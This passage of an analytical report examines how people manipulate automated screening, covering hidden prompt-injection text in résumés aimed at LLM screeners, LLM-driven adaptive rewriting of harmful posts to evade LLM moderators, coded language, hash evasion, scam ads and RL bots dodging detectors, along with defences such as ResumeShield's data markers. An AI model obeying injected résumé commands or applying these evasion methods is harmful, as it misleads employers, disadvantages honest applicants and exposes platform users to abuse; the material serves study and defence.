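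The reasoning setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and more reasoning costs more. If an employer had chosen the cheap setting for GPT-5 mini, nearly any hidden text could have fooled the screener. The smallest rates in the table may partly reflect chance, because a model can give different answers to the same résumé on different runs.

Keywords worked worst on most models, though the text real applicants hide overwhelmingly lists skills and experience. Applicants may be trying to influence a different kind of system. Mu and colleagues gave the whole profile to a language model, whereas many commercial systems match keywords first, and a parser may discard a command before any model reads it. Applicants may also be copying advice from before employers used language models.

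The GPT-5 models date from August 2025, and later models such as Claude Opus 5 resist injected commands much better in general tests. But that resistance doesn't help much against invented experience. A model that ignores every command in a résumé still has to use the applicant's account of her skills as evidence, and it can't detect that a paragraph was invisible unless the software passes on that information.

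Mu and colleagues also tried two defences. Telling the model to reject anyone who was trying to cheat left the success rate of the relaxed-requirements attack at about 81%. Training a model to point out instructions that don't belong in a document reduced the rate to 55%, and using both defences reduced it to 41%. However, using both also reduced the share of honest candidates the model accepted from 46% to 27%.

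### Does hidden text get anyone hired?

Recruiters doubt that these hidden prompts work. People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, quotes Nathalia Aryani, a human resources director, as saying that recruiters often assess applications in batches and stop once they have enough suitable people. Those candidates then face interviews and other checks. Some attempts are also discovered. The head of a captioning company found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job.

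These are good reasons to doubt that hidden text wins many jobs, but weaker reasons to doubt that it wins interviews. An applicant's rank matters more if software orders the list and the recruiter stops reading before the end.

Clubic mentions an American graduate who got one interview from 60 ordinary applications and six from 30 that contained hidden text. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance for one applicant picked in advance. But she may have changed other things too, and people who tried the trick and heard nothing are much less likely to appear in a news story.

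When an applicant gets onto a shortlist by using hidden text, the employer may waste an interview, but other applicants lose more. Suppose ten equally good people compete for three places, each with a 30% chance. If one secures a place with hidden text, the other nine compete for the remaining two, and each one's chance falls to about 22%.

### An opaque filter that makes its own mistakes

Many recruiters have some sympathy for the applicants. Sarah Franklin, who runs the HR software company Lattice, told Business Insider that hiring looks like a "black box" to candidates. Sven Wohlfahrt, an IT recruiter quoted in Știrile ProTV's *Candidații folosesc trucuri AI în CV-uri pentru a atrage atenția recrutorilor*, calls the trick unacceptable but thinks the real problem is that people feel they need it to be noticed. According to Black Enterprise, the recruiting executive Deepali Vyas argues that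 automated filters reject good candidates along with bad ones, especially people with unusual careers.

Mu and colleagues' results support the complaint. Before adding any hidden text, they had three models judge the same 463 pairs of candidates and jobs. A small DeepSeek model accepted 80% of the candidates as at least a potential match, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 20%. The two disagreed on 61% of the pairs. If each pair has a right answer, at least one of the two was wrong each time they disagreed, so one of them must have been wrong on at least 30% of the pairs.

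Three people with hiring experience didn't agree much either. They were unanimous on 25 of the 61 pairs they judged, so for many candidates there may be no clear right answer. But an applicant can fairly say that her result depends heavily on which product the employer bought.

Hidden text is still a poor remedy for such mistakes, because it helps unsuitable applicants as well as good ones the software has underrated. All three human judges agreed that 19 of the candidates were unsuitable. On average, the models rejected 95% of these candidates without hidden text but only 58% with it. Știrile ProTV warns that an applicant caught using it may be rejected at once and never learn why. An applicant who has the skills can get much of the same benefit by listing them openly in the words of the job posting.

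Suppose 1% of applicants hide text in their résumés to manipulate an automated screener, and this causes a wrong decision for 42% of them, while the screener misjudges 10% of everyone else. Each error caused by hidden text would have to be about 24 times as harmful as an ordinary error before manipulation did more harm overall. A wasted interview is far less harmful than that. On present evidence, random error is probably the bigger problem in résumé screening, and applicants suffer most of the harm from it.

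### Letters that anyone can write

A far more common form of manipulation is using a language model to write a tailored cover letter, which involves no hidden text and often no false statement. Before language models, writing a letter for a particular job took effort, and employers treated that effort as a sign of a good applicant. Economists call this a costly signal. It works when suitable applicants find the letter worth writing and others don't. Suppose a tailored letter is worth $5 to any applicant, and writing it takes $3 worth of time for a programmer who understands the job and $8 for one who doesn't. Only the first will write one. If a language model cuts the cost to ten cents for both, both will send good letters, and the employer can't use the letters to tell them apart.

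Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect in about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024 on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. They used a language model to grade how closely each application addressed the job. Before ChatGPT, an application one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs worth $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After ChatGPT's release, employers paid much less attention to tailoring, and it no longer predicted completion.

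Galdin and Silbert estimated the consequences by simulating the earlier market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers as a group lost almost nothing, because the people they hired were cheaper. The able workers who could no longer prove their ability lost the most. These figures come from a model, and nobody has observed shifts of that size.

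Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website after April 2023, when it gave some members a tool that writes tailored letters. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which letters the tool had written. People who had previously written the least tailored letters improved the most with the tool.

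Employers began to rely more on workers' records on the site, and the correlation between those records and replies rose by 22%. A record is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs in the first five months, though these figures could stay the same even if different people got the work. They also cite a laboratory study by Cowgill and colleagues (2026) in which generative AI made screening less accurate.

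No single applicant does much harm, and most would say they only wanted help with their writing. Together, though, they leave the employer unable to use a feature that used to work. Retraining the screener on recent applications would teach it to ignore the letters, but wouldn't restore the information they once carried.

### Applicants who are someone else

Some applicants lie about who they are. North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or borrowed identities and uses their wages to help fund its government. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, she kept employers' laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be logging in from the United States. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American companies and brought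 in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. The companies got some work for that money, so their net loss was presumably smaller, but they also gave strangers access to their systems.

KnowBe4, an American company that trains other firms' staff to recognise fraud, said in 2024 that it had hired one of these workers. He passed four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing wrong because he was using the identity of a real person with a clean record. The interviewers could confirm only that he looked like the photograph he had submitted, which he had altered with AI. The company discovered the deception when his new work laptop began loading malicious software.

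As with the wig in California, the checks depended on the applicant, and a more accurate ranking of résumés would not have helped. False applicants are probably much rarer than résumés with hidden keywords. But an intruder with a company laptop can easily do more than 24 times the damage of a wasted interview, so employers hiring for remote jobs have more to gain from verifying applicants' identities than from searching their résumés for white text.

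## Content moderation

Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software makes most of the initial moderation decisions. It either compares a post with material that reviewers have already banned or estimates whether a new post breaks the rules. Unlike job applicants rejected by hiring software, who seldom learn why, people who post on a social network can often see within minutes whether a post is still up. If it isn't, they can change a word and try again with little effort.

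### Matching and classifying

Platforms recognise banned material by computing a short code, called a hash, from each banned picture or video and comparing it with the hash of every upload. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when pictures look similar.

Suppose a moderation system gives each picture a 64-bit code and treats two pictures as the same if at most 10 bits differ. If unrelated pictures produce random bits, the chance of an accidental match is about one in 100 million. An uploader who crops and tints a banned picture until 16 bits differ will get it past the system. The operator could allow 16 differences, but that would raise the chance of an accidental match to about one in 26,000. With 800 banned pictures on the list, roughly 3% of innocent uploads would match at least one of them.

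A classifier can catch new material, but it works badly on kinds of material with few training examples. A determined user can also keep rewording a post until its score falls below the removal threshold.

### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook described its response in two statements, *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) and *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019).

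Users viewed the video fewer than 200 times during the 17-minute broadcast, and none of them reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. At the time, Facebook prioritized reports about recently ended broadcasts only if they concerned suicide, and the user who reported this one gave a different reason. Facebook removed the video after a call from the police. By then it had about 4,000 views, and a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy.

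Facebook's classifier had missed the original broadcast. Rosen explains that such a system needs thousands of examples, and that videos of this kind are rare. Footage from shooting games also looks similar, and if the system had flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers might have missed the real attack. This was a random error, since nothing suggests that the gunman shaped the broadcast to get past the classifier.

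Facebook then hashed the video and began blocking copies. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million copies, stopping more than 1.2 million of them at upload. The other 300,000 or so had already appeared on the site. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video.

Some of those versions came from a group of users who worked together, repeatedly editing the video to defeat the matching system. Many others were made without that aim, by people who filmed a television or computer screen with a phone or recorded their own screens, and by websites that re-cut the footage to attract visitors. Facebook added a system that matched the soundtrack, which could recognise a copy even when the picture had changed too much to match. It also shared the versions it had found with other companies.

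The statements don't include the number of the 300,000 copies that came from the organised group, so readers can't tell how much of the failure was due to manipulation and how much to accident. Rosen says matching had worked very well against official propaganda from the terrorist organisation ISIS, which its supporters also wanted to spread but television channels and ordinary users seldom rebroadcast. This comparison suggests that the organised group did so much damage partly because thousands of other people were altering the video at the same time.

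### Coded language

Users also disguise words. On TikTok, people write "seggs" for sex, "unalive" for kill and "le dollar bean" for lesbian. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) points out that this reverses the usual purpose of a code, because the writer wants as many people as possible to understand and only the software to miss the meaning.

Users can get around a company's list of forbidden words without seeing it, by noticing which posts disappear and copying the wording of those that stay up. But by the time a substitute is well known enough for a large audience to understand, the operator has thousands of examples from which to learn it. Users then need another one, much as the spammers described earlier moved from one set of innocent words to the next. *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (2025) models this process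 by dividing users' tactics into those that evade the rules and those that get the meaning across.

These two aims conflict, which is the basis of a reasonable objection to worrying about evasion. A writer who disguises a message well enough to fool the software may also lose the readers. Suppose 10,000 people would see a post if it stayed up:

| Disguise | Chance of staying up | Share who understand | Expected readers who understand |
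|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 100% | 500 |
| Light | 50% | 70% | 3,500 |
| Heavy | 95% | 10% | 950 |

The writer does best with a light disguise, but moderation has still cost him nearly two-thirds of his audience.

Fillies and colleagues tested whether disguised misinformation could evade detection and still be understood. They disguised one to five words in each of 20 false statements about COVID-19, using seven methods, then asked seven language models whether the statements contained misinformation. In a separate test, the models tried to restore the original words. Code words obscured the meaning before they prevented detection. The models could no longer restore most of the words after about one substitution, while six of the seven began to miss most of the false statements only after about two or three.

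Other methods worked better for evaders. When the researchers changed the spelling so that one word became another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast missed most of the misinformation after three or four changes, but could still restore most of the words after five. Simple misspellings such as "Kovit" fooled few of the models. The study used only language models as readers, and people who already know a code would understand much more of it.

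The objection is strongest for propaganda, which needs a mass audience. It matters less to a scammer who needs only a few victims, and hardly at all to someone sending abuse to one person who will work out what the message means.

### Altered text, then and now

Researchers were fooling moderation software with small changes to text well before moderation shifted to language models. In 2017 Hossein Hosseini and colleagues misspelled insults or put punctuation inside them, which lowered the toxicity scores that Google's Perspective tool gave them. In 2018 Tommi Gröndahl and colleagues got past several hate-speech classifiers by running words together and adding the word "love".

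Current language models cope with most misspellings, so researchers have turned to harder disguises. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Chinese text in which characters had been split into their visible parts or had parts replaced with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. Two people who saw the altered characters without context recovered the original 99% of the time.

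On a balanced set of 157 texts, the models chose the correct one of four labels 65% of the time with unaltered text. Accuracy fell to 60% when the researchers split characters and to 55% when they used foreign symbols. Across all the tests, the share of harmful texts the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and by 12.5 points when the researchers altered every character they could. Warning the models to expect disguised characters helped only slightly.

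The models' low accuracy on the unaltered text, 65%, doesn't measure how often they fail on ordinary posts. Some of the original posts already contained wording that users had disguised, and the people who labelled the posts often disagreed before settling on the final labels.

Those alterations followed fixed rules, whereas Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker that adapts in *EvoHarmBench*. They started with 5,002 posts, including gambling promotions, pornography and abuse, that had got past moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them. One language model rewrote the posts in groups of up to 25, and a second acted as the moderator. Over 12 rounds, the attacker used the moderator's decisions to improve its method. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed moderation and still conveyed the harmful meaning.

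| Moderator | Missed as posted | Missed after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |

Every post in the middle column had already evaded moderation on a real platform, so that column doesn't show an ordinary error rate either. But the average miss rate rose from 38% for those posts to 80% for the rewritten versions, which shows how much more an attacker can gain by adapting. In one group of gambling promotions, the moderators caught every original and missed 86% of the rewrites.

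Training three small models on past decisions (5,000 expert-labelled posts from a real platform) did little to help against the attacker. One model improved by about three percentage points, and the other two got slightly worse.

Unlike ordinary users, the attacker could read the moderator's reasons for each decision and submit hundreds of test posts without losing an account. It was also scored on the same posts it had practised on. However, rewrites it had developed against one model still worked about half the time on another, so a user could practise on a publicly available model before posting.

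The attacker's success depended heavily on the model that did the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacker succeeded 73% of the time with a DeepSeek model and 12% of the time with GPT-5.5, which mostly refused or produced harmless text. Jian and colleagues didn't measure how often the moderators removed innocent posts, so a system that blocked every post would have got a perfect score.

### Advertisers who are paid by results

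A fraudster who buys an advertisement learns how many people clicked on it and how much money they sent. He can drop the versions that fail and spend more on those that work. The platform also helps him find suitable victims. According to internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, described in Reuters articles reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them because the system shows users what seems to interest them.

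The first article, from November 2025, reported that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The company estimated that it showed users 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a "selective view" and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it covered many legitimate ads. He didn't provide a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

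Many of these advertisers hadn't fooled the software. Meta's systems had flagged them as suspicious, but the company banned an advertiser only when the software was at least 95% certain of fraud. If banning and doing nothing were the only choices, that threshold would minimise the total loss only if

$$0.95 \times L_{\text{missed}} = 0.05 \times L_{\text{banned}}$$

where $L_{\text{missed}}$ is the loss from leaving a fraudster alone and $L_{\text{banned}}$ the loss from banning an honest advertiser. The wrongful ban would have to be 19 times as costly. A company that loses revenue from every ban, while users bear most of the losses from fraud, has an obvious reason to set the threshold too high.

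Meta's third option was to charge suspected fraudsters more. Stone said that tests of this policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. Higher prices should stop the least profitable scams. If $1,000 of advertising brings in $1,500 from victims, a 60% surcharge turns the profit into a loss, but a scam that brings in $5,000 from the same advertising still makes $3,400.

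Reuters' second article, from December 2025, gives better evidence of how long such fraud persists. In 2024, scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content accounted for about 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from China. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and again let new Chinese advertising agencies onto its platforms, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

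So enforcement worked while it lasted. Fraudsters keep adapting, and PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads* quotes the view that those a platform can't identify as repeat offenders adjust their methods and try again. But Meta's decisions seem to have contributed at least as much to the rebound in China as the fraudsters' ingenuity did.

In December 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to assess and reduce the risk from scam ads. Smalley's *European Commission* (2026) reports that the ads had been displayed billions of times in the EU. Meta had not adapted its measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). Hindustan Times' *EU says Meta failing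 to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* quotes a senior EU official who called Meta's existing measures "easily circumventable".

Meta rejected the findings and can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### People and software against adaptive bots

Moderators also look for bots, or software-run accounts, that pose as people. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread political opinions while avoiding an automated detector. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 took an active part and could report accounts they suspected of being bots.

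Combining the judges' reports, with more weight for the better judges, caught 51% of the bots, and 67% of the accounts flagged this way were bots. Nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. The judges showed no sign of improving over the five days, though they never learned whether their reports were right.

Existing detectors did worse overall, and one flagged every account. After the researchers retrained the detectors on data from the experiment, the best combination of models caught 67.5% of the bots, and 83% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Adding the human reports raised the share of correct flags to 87% without changing the share of bots caught. People and software probably complemented each other because they tended to suspect different accounts.

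Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 77.7% to 79.5%. The published figures imply that the researchers evaluated only about 166 accounts, so the gain amounts to about three accounts. The paper gives a higher headline score, 0.801, for another way of combining people and models, but the precision and recall it reports for that method imply a score of only about 0.74.

About half of the evaluated accounts were bots, which also makes the results look better than they would on a network with fewer bots. The human reports wrongly flagged roughly 20 of the 86 real people. If only 1% of accounts were bots, similar error rates would produce more than 40 false accusations for every bot caught.

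### What a proactive rate leaves out

In answer to the European Commission, Meta said that it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Platforms call this kind of percentage a proactive rate:

$$\text{proactive rate} = \frac{\text{removed before any user report}}{\text{everything removed}}$$

This calculation leaves out ads that fool both the software and the users. Meta's figures imply that it removed about 146 million scam ads before anyone reported them and 13 million afterwards. If scammers had run another 100 million that nobody identified, the proactive rate would still be 92%, but Meta would have caught only 56% of all scam ads without users' help. Similarly, the 80% of Christchurch videos that Facebook blocked at upload is a share of only the copies it found.

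A platform can even raise its proactive rate by ignoring valid user reports. Suppose software removes 900 scam ads and users correctly report another 500. The platform's rate is 64% if it acts on every report, but 98% if it acts on only 4% of them. According to the documents that Reuters saw, Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages. Those reports weren't about ads, so they don't explain the 92%, but they show that the problem is real. A fall in user reports is just as ambiguous, because people may stop reporting scams if nothing happens.

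A platform can estimate the prevalence of banned material by having people check a random sample of what users saw. If 5 of 10,000 sampled views show banned material, the estimated prevalence is 0.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.12%. The estimate covers posts that the software missed, because they are as likely to enter the sample as any others with the same number of views.

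A prevalence estimate counts a disguised post only if the checkers recognise it and the rules cover it. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's policies as written. Prevalence estimates also provide little information about rare material that does great harm. The original Christchurch video had about 4,000 views, far too few to show up in a sample drawn from billions of views.

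### When evasion corrects a mistake

Many people use coded words to post things the rules allow. A sex educator may write "seggs", or a suicide-prevention volunteer "unalive", because earlier posts with the plain words disappeared. Like a qualified applicant's polished résumé, this manipulation prevents a wrong decision, because the plain wording would have led to a false positive.

Researchers have documented coded language mainly through TikTok creators. Fillies and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug interviewed creators and collected 70 examples. No reliable figure exists for how much coded language is lawful, so the number of disguised posts that stay up can't be used as a count of harmful posts.

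An operator who treats a disguise as evidence of harm can easily make moderation worse. If 950 of every 1,000 posts containing "unalive" are lawful, banning the word removes 19 lawful posts for each harmful one. Disguises can also harm the lawful writers who use them. In *SinoGlyphBench*, altering the characters increased by 4.7 percentage points the share of non-actionable texts that models wrongly flagged, and the researchers warn platforms against treating unusual writing as a sign of harm.

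## What defences cost honest users

Most defences against manipulation also harm honest users. A platform that bans the word "unalive" to catch harmful posts, for example, also removes lawful ones. Suppose a bank blocks every payment with a fraud score above 80, then lowers the limit to 60. It catches another 100 frauds a month and blocks another 5,000 honest payments. The bank keeps catching those extra frauds unless the thieves learn to keep their scores below 60. If they do, it still blocks the 5,000 honest payments, because those customers don't know they need to change anything.

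A stricter rule can keep hurting honest people after it has stopped working on cheats. A good defence makes cheating much harder and honest use only slightly harder.

### Features that are costly to fake

An operator can start by ignoring any feature that users can easily change, but such features often contain useful information, and dropping them all may leave little to base a decision on. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) instead kept these features and weighted each one to allow for how easily people can fake it. They tested this method in a field experiment in Kenya, which was, to their knowledge, the first to apply such decision rules to people with a real incentive to manipulate them.

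Many Kenyans borrow through apps that score applicants' credit by how they use their phones. Around the time of the experiment, 27% of adults had an outstanding loan from one of these apps. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people instead. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, and the app recorded more than 1,000 measures of how each person used their phone. In control weeks, people earned the same whatever they did, which revealed their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid them according to one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours.

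The researchers' model assumes that each further bit of faking is harder than the last. If a rule pays $\beta$ for each unit of a behaviour, and faking $\Delta$ units costs $\tfrac{1}{2}c\Delta^2$, a person does best by faking

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{c}$$

units. For example, an ordinary learned rule for guessing income deducted 0.395 cents for each text a person sent, because high earners sent fewer. With $c = 0.035$, the model predicts that someone who knew the rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week.

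An ordinary rule looks for the weights that best fit people's normal behaviour $x$. The manipulation-aware rule looks for the weights that will fit best after people have reacted to them, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(y - \alpha - \beta^{\top}(x + C^{-1}\beta)\big)^2\right]$$

where $y$ is the payment the researchers wanted each person to get, $\alpha$ a fixed amount, and $C$ the faking costs of all the behaviours. For income, this rule cut the deduction for each text to 0.107 cents, which lowers the predicted change to about three texts. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to fake.

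In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as, say, high earners or intelligent. It randomly assigned them an ordinary or a manipulation-aware rule. Some people saw the formula and a payment calculator, while others learned only which trait the app was predicting. With the formula, 75.4% of the measured changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 38.5% without it.

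The table shows the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error) across all the guesses.

| Conditions | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for faking | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. If the operator switched to the manipulation-aware rule at the same time, error would rise by only 9.3%. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), put this second figure at about 8%. Part of the advantage comes from the manipulation-aware rule's slightly lower error under secrecy, since its own error rose by 11% after disclosure. Its advantage over the ordinary rule under disclosure is unlikely to be chance, but its small advantage under secrecy might be. When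 nobody had a reason to fake, it was about 2% less accurate than the ordinary rule, a small loss for the protection it gives.

The experiment probably makes the method look somewhat better than it would be for a typical lender. The online appendix, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), explains that the researchers chose what to predict partly by looking for cases where the two rules differed enough. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income to begin with. Participants could earn no more than about $10 a week, which gave them far less reason to look for new tricks than a $30,000 theft does.

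### Honest people who don't adapt

A rule that expects everyone to exaggerate underrates people who don't. Suppose a lender adds $1 of credit for each call an applicant makes and subtracts $10 because the average applicant makes 10 extra calls. Someone who fakes nothing gets $10 less than she should, while someone who makes 20 extra calls gets $10 more. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. The rule couldn't correct for this difference, because a lender doesn't know how easily each applicant can change their behaviour.

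Pass-or-fail requirements can exclude people altogether. Suppose an employer responds to false claims about skills by requiring a certificate that costs $150. An applicant who values the chance of the job at $400 will pay for it. An equally skilled applicant who values the chance the same, but for whom sitting the exam would add $300 in lost wages and childcare, won't apply, and the employer won't know about her. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli and colleagues, 2019) studies this burden on qualified people. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2019) examines groups that face different costs of adapting.

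The employer's figures may look excellent if everyone it hires has the certificate and does the job well, but its records won't show who chose not to apply.

### The accuracy cost of a hardened model

Operators can also train a model to withstand manipulated inputs, but this has usually made it worse at ordinary cases. Ordinary training uses any pattern that helps to predict the answer, including those an attacker can easily change. A model trained to resist manipulation has to give up those patterns, and loses any accuracy they added on honest data. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, add that such training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training.

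They calculate how much accuracy is worth giving up. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by hardening. Suppose all errors cost the same, every attack fools the ordinary model, and the hardened model errs no more often under attack than on ordinary data. Leaving aside the cost of training, hardening then pays only if

$$z < pA$$

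If the system is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the company should accept a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy from a defence. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the maximum acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points.

The loss of accuracy has become much smaller on the standard image test. In the April 2026 RobustBench ranking, the leading hardened model was only 1.1 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than a model with ordinary training. It still got about a quarter of attacked pictures wrong, so Raff and colleagues' assumption about hardened models is too optimistic. Even so, it would make fewer mistakes overall than the ordinary model once attacks exceeded about 1.5% of inputs. In the 2018 comparison described earlier, the break-even point was 7.1%. The two comparisons used different models, but the break-even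 point has clearly fallen.

Even a 1.1-point drop in accuracy means 11,000 more mistakes per million honest cases. Defences can harm honest users far more outside image recognition. For example, when Mu and colleagues combined two defences for résumé screeners, the model rejected many more honest candidates.

Retraining on the latest attacks is the usual alternative, but as KataGo's repairs showed, it tends to stop the old attack and leave room for a new one. Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining with the faking costs they had measured in Kenya. After about four rounds, the retrained ordinary rule was nearly as good as the manipulation-aware one, but then it got worse. When the task was to guess intelligence, it eventually did worse than if it had never been retrained. Frequent retraining is also hard on honest applicants, because the advice in last quarter's refusal letter may no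 longer apply.

### Limits on attempts and feedback

Limiting attempts makes searching for an exploit slower and more expensive. Raff and colleagues also recommend barriers to entry, such as requiring a credit card or a security key to use the system.

These limits are hardest on honest people for whom the system already works badly. Suppose a face check locks customers out after three failures in a row, and that failures are independent. If it wrongly rejects most genuine customers on 5% of attempts, it locks out about one in 8,000 of them. If it reads some customers' faces poorly and rejects them on 40% of attempts, it locks out about one in 16 of them.

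An operator can also give users less feedback. If a bank stops explaining its refusals, thieves get no clues from them, but an honest customer can't find out that her file contains somebody else's debts.

Unusual use can also be a sign of an attack. Raff and colleagues give the example of a translation service whose customer appears to live in France but never translates to or from French. They suggest following up on such cases. Asking the customer a question seems sensible, but suspending the account would lock out an honest translator in Lyon who works between German and Polish.

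### Random rules

A fraudster can't prepare as well if he can't predict which filter he will face. Suppose a bank checks each payment with one of two filters, chosen at random with equal probability, and his disguise gets past one 80% of the time and the other 10%. Each attempt has a 45% chance of success, but over five independent attempts, his chance of succeeding at least once is 95%. Choosing filters at random therefore helps only if the bank also limits attempts.

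In Björkegren and colleagues' model, uncertainty discourages people who dislike risk but makes no difference to someone who cares only about the average payoff, as a professional fraudster with many accounts might. They also point out that uncertainty defeats a main purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how the system judges them. Two customers with identical payments could get different answers, and the only reason the bank could give would be chance.

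### Human review and spot checks

The bank that lowered its limit from 80 to 60 could have sent payments scoring between 60 and 80 to a reviewer instead of blocking them. Reviewing these 5,100 extra payments at five minutes each would take 425 hours a month. A mistake would then usually delay an honest customer's purchase rather than prevent it, but a thief who can keep his score below 60 would still avoid the reviewer.

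Random spot checks solve this problem because they can select any decision, whatever its score. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of decisions, which also helps auditors estimate how common manipulation could be. If they find none in 1,000 decisions, the true rate is probably no higher than 0.3%, provided they can recognise manipulation.

Spot checks deter people only if getting caught costs them something. Suppose cheating is worth $g$, the chance of getting caught is $q$ and the penalty is $F$. Cheating stops paying when

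$$qF > g$$

If cheating on a benefit claim is worth $200 and an agency checks 5% of claims, the penalty has to exceed $4,000 to deter cheating. Suppose there are 100,000 honest claimants and 1% of the checks on them end in a false accusation. The agency will wrongly fine 50 people $4,000 each, a total of $200,000. It can save money by checking only 1% of claims and raising the fine to $20,000. It will then wrongly fine ten people the same total, but each of them may be ruined. Few cheats could pay such a fine, so it would probably deter them less than the calculation suggests. A cheaper appeal or a smaller penalty for a first offence would protect honest claimants better than fewer checks.

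A moderate chance of detection may also help identify weak submissions. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* models researchers who hide instructions in their papers to influence AI peer reviewers. At intermediate detection rates, only researchers with weak papers take the risk, so a hidden instruction is evidence that the paper is weak. This may not hold in hiring, where good applicants may hide text because they think the software is screening them out.

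### Removing the channel

Honest users lose least when an operator can block a method that only cheats need. ResumeShield, the open-source software for résumé screeners that Barach released in September 2026, is designed to do this. It keeps only the text that a person would see on the page, deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, and blanks out phrases that resemble commands. It then puts the remaining text between two markers and instructs the language model to treat everything between them as information about the applicant, never as instructions. It also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so an applicant can't end the protected part early.

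Barach tested this on 104 invented résumés, 72 of which contained a command. Half the commands avoided wording that the filters recognised. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the result, for example by raising the applicant's score by more than 10 points out of 100.

| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Blanking out command phrases | 61.1% |
| Keeping only visible text | 33.3% |
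| All the filters | 16.7% |
| Markers alone | 0% |
| Filters and markers | 0% |

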